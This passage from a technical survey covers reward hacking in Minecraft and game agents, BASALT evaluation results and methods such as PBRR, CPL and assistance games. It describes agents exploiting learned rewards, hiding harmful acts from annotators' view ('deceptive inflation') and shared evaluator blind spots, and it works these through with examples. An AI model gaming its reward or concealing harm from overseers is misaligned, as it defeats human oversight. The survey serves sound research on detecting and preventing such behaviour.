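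In the first round, models that moved far from their starting policy ended up with negative scores from the simulated annotator. By the fourth round, scores stayed positive even at that distance. But most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some exploitation remained no matter how the researchers combined the labels, reward models and policies.

Two of their findings could be useful for game agents. First, reward models trained on all the labels so far did better than those trained only on the latest batch, probably in part because they had more data. Second, returning to the original policy before each round was the most reliable approach, whereas an agent that continued from an exploitative policy often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

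If the agent restarts in every round, it has to repeat its training each time, which takes a lot of compute when it needs a million episodes. Saving copies of the policy and returning to one from before the exploit began might take less. The penalty for drifting from the starting policy also gives annotators more time to notice an exploit.

The new labels also have to be independent of the old errors. Wang and colleagues warn that an evaluator and a policy that train together can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them. If a vision-language model labels failures as successes, relabeling with the same model will usually repeat the mistake.

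### Discounting uncertain rewards

Another remedy is to make the agent wary of rewards that may be wrong. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, trains several networks to estimate the value of each action and collects several reward ratings. The agent then chooses actions by the score

J = μ / (1 + λ(ασₘ + βσₕ)),

where μ is the average estimated value, σₘ measures disagreement between the networks, and σₕ measures disagreement between annotators. The experiments use λ = 2 and α = β = 0.5.

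Suppose one action has an estimated value of 10 and both kinds of disagreement are 0.5. Its score is 10 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 5. Another action has an estimated value of 12, but the networks disagree by 2 and the annotators by 3, an average of 2.5. Its score is 12 / (1 + 2 × 2.5) = 2, so the agent chooses the first action.

Singha tested the method in small grid worlds where reaching the goal earned 10 points and trap squares earned 4, although the true objective penalised traps. On the largest grid, an agent using the method visited traps 274 times, compared with about 4,290 for a standard agent, a reduction of 94 per cent. To avoid the traps, the agent had to act on its uncertainty as well as measure it. In a smaller test, an agent that measured both kinds of disagreement but ignored them visited traps 13.5 times, compared with 16.2 for a standard agent and about zero for the full method.

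These results are less impressive than they look. The annotators were programs, and Singha designed one to rate the traps especially erratically, so the disagreement directly marked the squares that the agent should avoid. The agent's true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but was still negative. Singha reports that the gap between observed and true return shrank by 96 per cent, but the listed returns imply 83 per cent.

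On simulated walking robots, Singha treats returns well above those of a reference policy as a sign of exploitation. A higher return is weak evidence of this because it could also mean better walking. The method takes two to three times as much computation, and a strong penalty can discourage exploration.

A more basic limitation is that a group of reward models can agree and all be wrong. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging more reward models brings performance closer to the optimum if the models are unbiased. With n models, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many models halve it. If the models share a bias, however, averaging leads to the policy that is best under the biased reward. Several reward models trained on the robot hand clips would probably agree with the annotators that the hand was holding the object, so discounting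 would do nothing.

### Repairing a flawed reward

Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), the method proposed in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, starts from a reward that someone has written by hand. It uses the agent's exploits to find out what is wrong with that reward. The method also needs a reference policy, such as one cloned from a few demonstrations, and repeats four steps:

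1. An agent trains on the current reward.
2. A program pairs recordings of this agent with recordings of the reference policy.
3. An annotator chooses the better recording in each pair.
4. A network learns a correction g, and the new reward is the hand-written reward plus g.

The correction minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = preference loss + λ₁ × average of [g(1)² + g(2)²] + λ₂ × average of g(preferred)².

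Here g(1), g(2) and g(preferred) are the total corrections for whole recordings. The preference loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss. The second part discourages changes to the reward of either recording in pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. The third discourages changes to the reward of the preferred recording in pairs that the hand-written reward ranks wrongly. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ shrink over time, so the correction can eventually grow where the preferences require it.

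In a boat race, the hand-written reward might give 120 points for circling in a lagoon and 100 for finishing the course, but the annotator prefers the boat that finishes. The network could fix the ranking by adding 25 points for finishing or by taking 25 away from circling. The third part of the loss favours taking points from circling. This matters because the reference policy may be mediocre, and raising the reward for everything it does would teach the agent to copy that policy's mistakes.

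The researchers tested PBRR on four tasks whose rewards were known to cause reward hacking.

| Task | Flaw in the hand-written reward | What the agent learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Set pandemic restrictions | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keep strict restrictions even when infections are low |
| Give insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifice the patient's health to save money |
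| Control self-driving cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Block a slip road so that other cars cannot join |
| Water tomatoes in a grid world | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Go to a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

After two corrections, PBRR did substantially better than every alternative on three of the four tasks. On the traffic task, it matched a reward model learned entirely from preferences. By the end, it had matched or beaten every alternative on all four tasks, and its agents outperformed the reference policies. One alternative, the residual reward method of Cao and colleagues, also learns a correction, but it chooses pairs by uncertainty and has no reference policy. This method failed to fix some of the rewards even after many comparisons.

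Both of PBRR's new components helped. Training was much less stable with the standard preference loss alone. Adding PBRR's loss to the other correction methods did not make them as efficient as PBRR, except on the traffic task. PBRR still did at least as well as the alternatives when the reference policy was an untrained network.

These results are encouraging, but they come from only three training runs per method, and all the labels were synthetic. The annotator compared the true total rewards of whole episodes, which a person could not calculate by watching. In the insulin task, each episode lasts 5,760 steps. Training for longer on the repaired reward in that task eventually made the agent worse, so the repair had not removed every loophole.

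For the waterfall task, the hand-written reward could give a point for having falling water in view at the end. The agent would learn to walk up to a natural waterfall. The cloned BASALT baseline does much the same, so comparing the two would reveal little. PBRR would need a reference policy that at least sometimes pours its own water.

### Long episodes and hidden damage

Online feedback works best when an exploit appears in most of the recordings. If an agent circles forever, almost every clip shows the circling, and annotators can mark it down immediately. Minecraft agents can also do harm that lasts only a few seconds in a long episode, which annotators are less likely to see.

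Suppose an agent building a house spends five seconds digging up a wheat field. If the episode is as long as an average human recording, a random two-second clip has slightly less than a 2 per cent chance of showing any of the digging. If the agent does this in one episode in ten, 500 comparisons will include about two clips that show it. The annotator might overlook the digging in both clips, or prefer each one because the clip beside it is worse. Whole recordings would show the damage every time it happened, but annotators could compare far fewer of them.

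Off-camera damage is harder to correct because more labels may not help. In Minecraft, annotators usually see what the agent sees, so the agent controls their view. When the reward depends on what is visible, training can easily lead an agent to point the camera away, as happened with the diamond-seeking agent that looked up or down to keep lava out of view.

Suppose a finished animal pen is worth 10 points, an unfinished one is worth nothing, and stealing the animals from a villager deducts 8 points. An annotator sees only the finished pen and assumes that one agent in ten steals, so the annotator values every finished pen at 10 − 0.8 = 9.2 points. An honest agent finishes 70 per cent of its pens because wild animals wander off, while a thieving agent finishes 95 per cent.

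| Agent | Value to the annotator | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 × 9.2 = 6.4 | 0.70 × 10 = 7.0 |
| Thieving | 0.95 × 9.2 = 8.7 | 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 |

Annotators would keep favouring the thief, however many new labels the researchers collected. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, where the agent's behaviour looks better than it is. They also describe overjustification, where an agent gives up some true reward to make a better impression. For example, an honest agent might waste time leading each animal slowly past the camera. They prove that if an agent trained on such feedback is suboptimal, it must show at least one of these problems, provided that each situation always looks the same to the annotator.

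In theory, the problem disappears if annotators know exactly how the agent behaves and reason perfectly about what they cannot see. Lang and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic, but the result is a reason to give annotators more information instead of more clips. A simulator can record every block the agent breaks and every villager it hits. Researchers could show annotators this record with the video, or replay the episode from a second camera. BASALT entrants may not read the simulator's internal state, but other projects could.

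Online feedback is therefore probably necessary for tasks like these, but not sufficient. It needs to come with a record of the whole episode. Even then, the agent may find a harmful shortcut that the record omits, because someone has to decide in advance which events to log.

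## Testing an agent when there is no score

An agent that exploits its reward model gets a high score from it, so researchers cannot use the learned reward to check whether training worked. Tasks like the waterfall have no programmed score to use instead. The BASALT organisers therefore asked people to compare videos of finished agents, much as annotators compare clips during training.

### How BASALT ranks agents

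Shah and colleagues describe the procedure for the 2021 competition, and the organisers kept its main steps in 2022:

1. Each agent attempts every task in a fixed set of test worlds. Minecraft generates a world from a number called a seed, so agents with the same seed start in the same place with the same surroundings.
2. A program selects a task, a seed and two agents, and shows a judge the two videos.
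3. The judge, who has the same task description as the competitors, says which agent did better or calls it a draw.
4. A rating system called TrueSkill uses all the answers for a task to give each agent a rating.
5. The organisers put the ratings for the four tasks on a common scale and combine them.

Microsoft researchers designed TrueSkill to rank players of online games. It describes each agent's skill by a mean μ, which is the best estimate so far, and a standard deviation σ, which measures how uncertain that estimate is. It also assumes that performance varies from match to match by an amount β. Leaving draws aside, the chance that agent A beats agent B is

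P = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(2β² + σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is close to the Bradley-Terry model, with a slightly different curve.

With the standard settings, a new agent starts with μ = 25 and σ = 8.3, and β is 4.2. If after many matches two agents have μ = 28 and μ = 24, each with σ = 1, the first has about a 75 per cent chance of beating the second. A win raises the winner's mean and lowers the loser's, and an unexpected win moves both means further. A draw pulls the two means together.

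Milani and colleagues chose TrueSkill over Elo, the system used in chess, partly because Elo doesn't estimate uncertainty. Elo is a reasonable substitute if researchers only need a ranking. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot and Kaisers, 2026) found Elo consistently reliable in practice, although a newer method did significantly better on data from Atari agents.

### Why the common scale has a floor

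A task on which agents differ widely would dominate a plain average of the ratings. The organisers therefore convert each rating x to

score = (x − m) / max(s, 1),

where m is the mean and s the standard deviation of all the agents' ratings on that task. The floor of 1 matters when the agents are nearly equal.

The 11 agents in 2021, including the organisers' baseline, were nearly equal at building houses. Their ratings lay within 0.30 points of each other, with a standard deviation of only 0.09. A team called mina had the highest rating, 0.18 points above the mean. Dividing that lead by the floor of 1 gives a score of 0.18. Without the floor, it would be divided by the standard deviation, giving about 2, a very large lead on this scale. But the uncertainty in a single agent's TrueSkill rating was typically around 0.7 points, so mina's lead was probably noise.

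The published scores are precise enough to recalculate the results without a floor on any task.

| Team | House score | House score without floor | Overall score | Overall score without floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | −0.06 | −0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| obsidian | 0.15 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 1.28 |
| NotYourRL | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| mina | 0.18 | 1.97 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

KAIROS, which won the competition, would have come fourth, largely because of differences between houses that the judges could hardly tell apart.

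Even with the floor, scores can be compared only within the same group of agents. The winners scored 0.67 in 2021 and 0.73 in 2022, but this does not show that agents improved, because the 2022 group also included two people and an agent that acted at random.

### The 2021 competition

KAIROS won with a state machine, a program that moves through a fixed sequence of stages, changing stage when it detects a certain situation. *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks* (Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues, 2022) reports that people labelled 81,888 images from the demonstrations with descriptions such as "inside cave" or "at the top", and a neural network learned to recognise these situations. A second network learned to move around by imitating the demonstrations, and hand-written scripts handled most of the rest.

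The agent made a waterfall in four stages:

1. It wandered until the first network detected that it was at the top of a mountain.
2. It stacked extra blocks to make the waterfall higher.
3. It looked down and emptied its bucket.
4. It walked forward, turned round and threw the snowball to take the picture.

No part of the agent judged whether the waterfall was beautiful. The designers had decided in advance that a higher one would look better.

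For the animal pen, the agent also had to remember where it had seen animals, but the rules did not let it read its own position. The program estimated the position from the agent's actions. Minecraft players walk at about 4.3 metres a second, so the program added 0.216 metres for each step forward. The estimate became wrong when the agent was stuck behind an obstacle, because the program still counted its attempted steps.

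Second place went to obsidian, which used the imitation method IQ-Learn. Its network had a memory, which helped it stay near a finished waterfall and end the episode instead of walking away. NotYourRL came third with a policy trained by imitation, after dropping its reward model.

Each of the three teams had the top score on a different task. KAIROS scored 2.81 on the waterfall, where no other team scored more than 0.21, but was below average at finding caves and building houses. The best cave score was obsidian's 1.07, and the best pen score was NotYourRL's 1.59. Shah and colleagues say that a second round of judging could plausibly have ranked the three differently. No team made much progress on the house, and even the best agents found caves far less often than people do.

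None of these teams used online human feedback, so the 2021 results do not test it. Teams also had little reliable information about their own progress. A public leaderboard ranked entries during the competition, but it was based on too few comparisons, and the final ranking was completely different. The final ranking took thousands of comparisons, more than a team could collect each time it changed its agent.

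Goecks and colleagues later tested their agent against three alternatives, using 268 comparisons by seven judges. The average TrueSkill ratings over the four tasks were 20.3 for behavioural cloning, 24.2 for a version of the state machine that moved at random, 25.5 for the full state machine and 32.6 for people. The scripts and the image classifier clearly helped. The benefit of learned movement is less certain, because the 1.3-point gap between the two state machines is smaller than the uncertainty in either rating.

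On the waterfall task, the judges preferred the full state machine to people in 70 per cent of direct comparisons. But each pair of players was compared only about 11 times per task, and the researchers say the people in the recordings were not always able or willing to do the task as described. In 2022 the organisers used two expert players instead, and both made much better waterfalls than any agent.

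### The 2022 competition

The table shows selected results from the 2022 competition, as Milani and colleagues list them. The retrospective's text gives the winner, GoUp, a total of 2.09, which is neither the average nor the sum of its scores.

| Player | Average | Waterfall | House | Cave | Animal pen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second expert | 2.43 | 2.42 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.46 |
| First expert | 2.17 | 1.94 | 2.28 | 1.94 | 2.52 |
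| GoUp | 0.73 | 1.21 | 1.11 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.43 | −0.18 | 0.21 | −0.20 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.42 | −0.43 | −0.19 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.41 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.57 | −0.41 |
| Random actions | −1.35 | −1.29 | −1.16 | −1.80 | −1.14 |

GoUp split every task into walking around to find a target and doing a job there. The pretrained Minecraft player did the walking, image detectors found the target, and hand-written scripts did the job. The detectors were trained on about 10,000 labelled images of caves and holes, 4,000 of animals, 10,000 of ground that was or wasn't flat, and 1,750 for recognising mountain tops.

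To build a house, GoUp first looked for flat ground. When the detector found some, a script moved the agent around and used the change in the image to check whether the ground was flat. The agent could level small bumps by digging or placing blocks, and it moved on if that failed. It then ran separate scripts for pillars, walls and doors, using straight lines in the image to keep facing the right way.

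UniTeam copied people more directly. It used the pretrained player's network to convert short stretches of the demonstrations, and what the agent had just seen, into lists of numbers. The agent found the closest match and repeated the actions the person had taken next. It searched again after 128 steps (6.4 seconds), or sooner if its situation had become too different from the recording. This worked best for finding caves, where a few seconds of sensible walking are useful whichever recording they come from. Building a house takes hundreds of actions that fit together, which an agent is unlikely to produce by switching between recordings of different houses.

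The third-placed team, voggite, improved on behavioural cloning by giving rare actions more weight in training. In a waterfall recording, pouring the water is one of the few actions that matter. Voggite scored 0.43 on that task, compared with −0.23 for the baseline. The team also wrote rules by hand, such as one that made the agent less likely to walk forward once it had started building.

Scripts were therefore important to the winners in both years, even though the organisers wanted to encourage learning from human feedback. The organisers allowed any method and offered separate prizes for research. GoUp's approach is practical for these four tasks, but each new kind of task would need new scripts and probably new labelled images.

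### What the results say about preference learning

KAIROS and KABasalt, the two teams that worked on preference learning in 2022, scored 0.04 and 0.06 points below the cloning baseline. These gaps are very small compared with the roughly 2.5 points between the baseline and the experts. KAIROS did slightly better than the baseline at finding caves and building houses, and worse on the other two tasks. The results are good evidence that neither entry improved much on the baseline, but they don't reliably show that using preferences made the agents worse.

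Both teams had very limited resources. The four days of computing, on a graphics card from 2014, and the ten hours of human feedback come to one day and 2.5 hours per task if split evenly. At the Atari experiments' rate of 750 short clips an hour, people could produce about 1,900 labels in 2.5 hours. In the same time, they could compare only about 54 pairs of average-length waterfall recordings if they watched the recordings one after the other.

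The entries were also unfinished versions of the method. KABasalt was still developing its solution after the competition. KAIROS trained its agent on demonstrations and preferences together, so its score does not show what the preferences contributed. To measure that, researchers would have to train the same agent with and without preference labels and have judges compare the two. DeepMind made a similar comparison in the Playhouse, where agents trained with human feedback did better than cloned agents, but DeepMind had more than five million annotator marks.

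### How good the judges were

In 2022 the organisers recruited judges through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Judges needed at least 10,000 completed jobs, an acceptance rate of 99 per cent, and a score of 65 per cent on a quiz about Minecraft. They also had to justify each choice in at least 100 characters.

The organisers checked these justifications for copied or irrelevant text and removed 417 answers, about 12 per cent of the total. That left 3,049 valid answers from 65 people, each of whom gave at most about a tenth. Milani and colleagues found that the written justifications helped substantially in spotting careless answers, which would have gone unnoticed if people had only chosen left or right.

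Draws made up 28 to 44 per cent of the answers, compared with 80 per cent in 2021. They were most common for the animal pen and the house, at 44 per cent each. The organisers collected extra answers for those two tasks to get more stable ratings. A draw can be a good answer when two agents fail in the same way, but it does not help to rank them.

Judges spent an average of about five minutes on each comparison, and just over six on houses. House recordings could run up to 12 minutes, so watching two full-length ones would take 12 minutes even if a judge played both at once. Judges probably skipped through some of the longer videos and could have missed a few seconds of damage to a village.

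The evaluation cost $14,849, or nearly $5 per valid answer. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a label on short Atari clips cost less than one cent. Human judgment of whole episodes is therefore affordable for a final test, but expensive to repeat after every change to an agent.

### A leaderboard that researchers can reuse

*BEDD*, the dataset that Milani and colleagues released in 2023, reduces the work of testing new agents. It contains the 3,049 comparisons, the videos that the judges watched, and software for collecting more comparisons. Researchers can record a new agent in the same worlds and have people compare the recording with the stored videos of 17 other players, without repeating the comparisons between those players. The old agents also give different research groups a common point of reference.

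The judges also answered questions about particular parts of each task, which brings the total to 27,905 comparison points. Unlike an overall rating, these answers can show why an agent did badly. GoUp's agent, for example, was reasonably good at searching for caves and reaching places likely to have them, but it struggled to find the caves. Milani and colleagues suggest that its cave detector was the weak point.

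The written justifications are harder to use automatically. A program classified them as positive, neutral or negative, but its results did not differ significantly between comparisons involving GoUp and those involving the random agent, even though GoUp's rating was far higher. One likely reason is that each comment covers two players, so a judge may be praising the random agent's opponent.

The dataset also includes 361 hours of demonstrations for training. Its main weakness as a test is that the seeds are public, so a team could tune an agent to those worlds. The organisers did not record the judges' backgrounds, and all the task descriptions were in English, so the dataset cannot show whether people from different cultures differ in which waterfalls they prefer.

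### Why automatic tests can mislead

Because human judging is slow, researchers often track an agent's progress with automatic tests. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), by DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team, measured how well such tests agree with human judgments. The team had people give instructions to agents in the Playhouse and judge the results live, which took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent. It then ranked the agents by three other measures and compared each ranking with the live one using rank correlation, where 1 means the two orders are identical and 0 means they are unrelated.

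| Measure | Rank correlation with live human judgment |
|---|---|
| How well the agent predicts people's recorded actions | 0.46 |
| Success on scripted tasks | 0.64 |
| Human ratings of recorded scenarios | 0.81 |

Testing an agent on how well it predicts people's actions has the same weakness as behavioural cloning, because a step spent doing nothing counts as much as one spent grasping an object. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021) reports that some changes to the network improved its predictions but made the agent behave worse.

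A scripted task gives the agent an instruction in a fixed form and uses a program to check for success. The programmer must decide, for example, how high an agent has to raise an object before it counts as lifted. When people attempted such tasks for *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), their judgment of when they had finished did not always match the program's criteria. Scripted tasks also cover only a small part of what people ask for. An agent that cannot speak could get top marks for moving objects and still be of little use to someone who asks it a question.

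*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the clearest evidence that a team relying on scripted tasks alone could pick the wrong agent. The agent trained on programmed rewards did well on its six scripted tasks, but it struggled with live instructions and scored poorly when people rated it on 162 scenarios from real interactions. The agent trained on human feedback did well on both human tests.

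The human-rated scenarios in the table are a compromise between scripted and live tests. The program replays a recorded interaction up to a chosen moment, such as just after an instruction, and then the agent takes over. People watch the agent and mark whether it succeeded. This took less than a sixth as much human time as live testing, and every agent faced the same situations. In live tests, people tended to give easier instructions to weaker agents, which made those agents look better than they were.

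Results also need to be broken down by type of task, because an agent that could not see did reasonably well on questions, presumably by guessing common answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions. The recorded person cannot respond to the agent, so the test does not cover conversations. That would matter little in the BASALT tasks, which the agent does alone. A Minecraft version of the test could start the agent on a mountain with a full bucket and check whether it can make a waterfall, separately from whether it can find a mountain.

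### Recent tests in Minecraft

Newer evaluations have replaced some human judges with models or programmed rules. *MCU* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023; published version 2025) is a benchmark with a collection of 3,452 basic Minecraft tasks. The language model GPT-4o writes criteria for each task, then scores frames from the agent's video on six aspects of performance. The scores agreed with human ratings 91.5 per cent of the time. In a trial with 30 samples, the model cost about an eighth as much as people and was nearly five times as fast. The model did worse without written criteria. By its scores, agents had made progress in completing tasks but were still weak in creativity and in noticing their own mistakes.

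The model's agreement with people is encouraging for comparing agents that never trained on its scores. But the benchmark's software also lets researchers use those scores as a reward. An agent trained that way could learn to exploit the model's errors, which would make the model a poor choice for testing that agent.

*MineExplorer* uses programmed milestones but has people check both the tasks and the agent. Raters look for missing prerequisites and steps in the wrong order, and judge whether the scene allows a fair test. This is a sensible precaution when a program generates the scenes, since an agent can fail just because the task is impossible.

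In October 2026, Ryu and colleagues tested their agent, Mirror, on the BASALT tasks in the 2022 test worlds, using fixed rules instead of human judges to determine success. After five hours of practice at following generated videos of each task, Mirror had the highest success rates at finding caves and making waterfalls, and it outperformed every method that did not rely on hand-written rules.

They also report that, to their knowledge, no earlier agent had completed the waterfall task using learned behaviour alone. UniTeam, KAIROS and the cloning baseline received different waterfall scores in 2022, but the judges must mostly have been ranking unfinished attempts. One judge explained a choice by saying that the better player "didn't finish the tasks" but at least seemed to know how to move around. The small differences between the preference-learning teams and the baseline on this task may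 therefore reflect how well the agents moved around more than how well they made waterfalls.

Success rules avoid that confusion and allow a fair comparison of how often agents finish, but they don't measure which finished waterfall is more beautiful. Now that a learned agent can complete the task, judges could compare Mirror's finished waterfalls with people's, which was hardly possible with the learned agents of 2022.

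## Methods that do without a learned preference reward

Mirror learned to complete the waterfall task without any preference labels. Other researchers have trained or directed agents in open-ended worlds without learning a reward from human comparisons. Their agents work from demonstrations, a picture of the goal, the actions of a person building beside them, or an instruction in words. One method still uses human comparisons, but without a reward model.

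### Recovering values from demonstrations

Behavioural cloning trains an agent to copy each recorded action without accounting for its consequences, so an agent that strays from the recorded situations has little to guide it back. IQ-Learn, which Divyansh Garg and colleagues published in 2021, also needs only demonstrations, but it learns a value Q(s, a) that covers the reward for taking action a in situation s and for everything likely to follow.

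The same numbers provide both a policy and a reward. Let V(s) = ln Σₐ exp Q(s, a), which is close to the value of the best action. The policy chooses action a with probability exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and the reward for an action that leads from s to s′ is

r = Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

Suppose an agent stands on a ledge with a full bucket, and Q is 5 for pouring and 2 for walking on. V(s) is then 5.05, and the agent pours 95 per cent of the time. If the situation after pouring has a value of 3 and γ is 0.99, the reward for pouring is 5 − 2.97 = 2.03. Training raises the rewards of the demonstrated steps while holding down the general level of V. Earlier methods for inferring a reward from demonstrations alternate between updating the reward and the policy. Shah and colleagues explain that IQ-Learn needs only one training loop because both can be computed from Q.

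The best evidence for IQ-Learn in an open-ended world comes from obsidian, the team that finished second in the 2021 BASALT competition. Its agent learned from the demonstrations and its own play. It outscored the cloning baseline by 1.33 points at finding caves, 1.04 at building pens, 0.64 at making waterfalls and 0.27 at building houses. IQ-Learn may not account for all of these gains, since the team also gave the agent a memory and removed idle steps from the demonstrations. The agent tended to end episodes too early, so the team let it stop only when it was sufficiently confident.

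IQ-Learn infers a reward that explains what people did in recorded demonstrations. If the Minecraft recordings include one beautiful waterfall and one dull one, it treats both as examples to follow. Preference labels can rank the two, and they can come from people who judge waterfalls well but play Minecraft badly.

### Giving the agent a picture of the goal

Recording demonstrations for every new task takes time. Goal-conditioning avoids this by training one agent that receives the goal as part of its input. Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) introduced Pan, a 4-billion-parameter model that receives its goals as pictures. Pantograph is a robotics company that uses video games as a testing ground.

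Pan learned mostly from ordinary gameplay videos, which contain neither rewards nor key presses. To make up for the missing rewards, Pantograph used later frames of a video as goals for earlier ones, a technique called hindsight relabelling. If a player tries to build a tower, falls off and lands in a lake, the video can still serve as an example of how to reach the lake. An hour of video at 20 frames a second has 72,000 frames, which make about 2.6 billion pairs of an earlier and a later frame, and nobody has to label them.

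A network can learn from such examples a value V(s, g), which is roughly the probability that the goal frame g will appear sometime after situation s. It can also learn to predict the likely next frame when a player is heading for g. Neither requires knowing which keys the player pressed. Pantograph then used a smaller set of recordings that included actions to teach the model to play. The value function makes this last step easier because the agent only has to look one step ahead. If placing a block raises the probability of reaching the tower picture from 0.30 to 0.35 and turning away lowers it to 0.20, the agent should place the block.

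Alex, a founder of Pantograph, wrote in an online discussion that the training videos totaled about 500,000 hours. That is roughly seven times what Baker and colleagues used for their pretrained player.

Pantograph reports that Pan can fight monsters, search for particular objects, cross difficult obstacle courses and build structures on command. Example goals include extending a cobblestone wall, filling a gap in a village wall, adding a wooden floor to a house and hoeing three blocks of soil. Pantograph did not train Pan specifically on any of these goals, which are much more varied than the four BASALT tasks. But Alex says that Pan is a lot less consistent than conventional computer-controlled game characters, and it does not understand language yet.

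*Scalable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Generalizable Spatial Intelligence in Visuomotor Agents* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Minecraft agents on automatically generated tasks whose goals came from a different camera view. This training made the agents four times as successful at interacting with their targets.

Pantograph's report has a section on reward hacking, which is possible when goals are given as pictures. An agent succeeds when its screen matches the picture, regardless of how it got the match. Given a picture of a tower, it could walk to a similar tower that already exists, or build only the side that faces the camera.

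Some goals are also hard to specify with a picture. A picture of two sheep in a pen does not show whether they came from a villager's farm. A picture of a waterfall shows only one of the thousands the person would accept, and they might like many of the others better. The agent cannot tell which details matter, so it may treat the shape of the hills as part of the goal. Someone who can supply a picture of the ideal waterfall for a particular mountain has already made most of the creative decisions. Annotators giving preference labels could also miss that the sheep were stolen if they saw only the finished pen, but they can recognise a good waterfall that they could not have pictured in advance.

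Pantograph notes that any description of what happens later in a video could serve as the goal. A sentence would leave more details unspecified than a picture, but it would still not rank the waterfalls that match it.

### Training the policy directly on comparisons

Comparisons can rank waterfalls without a separate reward model. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, derived a way to train the policy on the labels themselves. Their method, CPL, starts from the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which people prefer the clip that falls less far short of the best possible behaviour. Leaving out the discount on later steps, the derivation goes as follows:

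1. Let A(s, a) be the advantage of an action under the best policy, which is the negative of its regret. If A₁ and A₂ are the total advantages of two clips, the chance of preferring clip 1 is 1 / (1 + exp(−(A₁ − A₂))).
2. Suppose the best policy maximises reward plus a bonus for varied actions, with weight α. A standard result then gives its action probabilities as π(a | s) = exp(A(s, a) / α).
3. Taking logarithms gives A(s, a) = α ln π(a | s).
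4. Let L₁ and L₂ be the sums of ln π(a | s) over the two clips. Replacing the advantages in step 1 gives

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(L₁ − L₂))).

The reward no longer appears, leaving the policy as the only unknown. Training the policy with the usual cross-entropy loss makes the actions in preferred clips more likely relative to those in rejected clips.

In an example with α = 1, two clips have two steps each. The policy gives the actions in the first clip probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and those in the second 0.5 and 0.1. The products are 0.20 and 0.05, so the predicted chance that the annotator prefers the first clip is 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.05), or 80 per cent. If the annotator chooses the second clip, training shifts probability towards its actions.

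This also fixes the zero point, which ordinary reward models leave undetermined, because adding a constant to every ln π would mean the action probabilities no longer sum to 1.

When there are few labels, many policies fit them equally well, including some that favour actions that are not in the recorded data. Hejna and colleagues therefore gave the losing clip's sum a smaller weight in the formula, which lowers the loss for policies that keep to the recorded actions.

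The tests of CPL used six tasks with a simulated robot arm. The clips came from policies that succeeded about half the time, and a program labelled them by estimated regret, which is how CPL assumes people judge. The main alternative learned a reward from the same labels, then used it to train a policy on the same clips. With one label for every two clips, CPL did better on five of the six tasks when the policy received measurements such as positions. When the policy received images, the two methods performed about equally on most tasks, but CPL trained in 10.2 hours and the alternative took 16.5. Reinforcement learning on a learned reward did not consistently beat CPL, even with 3.84 million extra steps of practice.

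CPL had mixed results with real human labels. The tests used four datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, each with 100 or 500 labels. CPL was clearly best on one dataset but far behind Preference Transformer on another, scoring 48 against 77. Because there were so few labels, the researchers first trained a network to predict people's choices between whole clips, then used it to label many more pairs. They therefore still needed a learned model of the annotators, although it did not assign rewards to single steps.

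The method that tuned the goals of GROOT and STEVE-1 is closely related to CPL. It has worked in Minecraft, though mostly with the game's rewards in place of human judgments. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method for training language models, is a special case of CPL in which each clip is one step long and both clips in a pair start in the same situation. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes versions of DPO for language agents and robots.

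*Agentic-DPO* (2026) applies the idea to language agents without human comparisons. At each step of a recorded expert demonstration, it treats the expert's action as better than the one the agent would have taken. This is efficient when the expert is reliably right, but it never ranks two of the agent's own attempts, and neither do the automatic labels in the BASALT competition.

CPL does rank them, but it learns only from clips that already exist. A reward model can score behaviour that nobody has labelled, so an agent can practise for a million episodes using a few thousand labels and may discover a better waterfall than any in the recordings. That much practice also gives the agent many chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes, a danger that CPL largely avoids. Hejna and colleagues leave a version with online feedback to future work. They also note that long clips use a lot of GPU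 memory, which would be a problem for house-building recordings with thousands of steps.

### Learning the goal while helping

Assistance games put a person and an agent in the same world, so the agent can learn what the person wants from what they do. When someone builds a house, for example, each block they place reveals a lot about their plan for it. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a Minecraft assistant this way in *AssistanceZero*.

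Formally, an assistance game has two players, a human H and an assistant R. At each step t, both act in the situation sₜ and receive the same reward, R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ), where aₜᴴ and aₜᴿ are their actions. The parameter θ describes the goal, and only the human knows it. The assistant chooses its actions from the history of situations and actions so far. Its task is to maximise

J = E[Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)],

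the average discounted total over all the goals the person might have.

The assistant therefore has a reason to find out what the person wants before committing. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that it also has no reason to deceive the person, because its reward depends on the true goal and not on what the person believes. In the animal-pen example, the thief would gain nothing by keeping the theft off camera.

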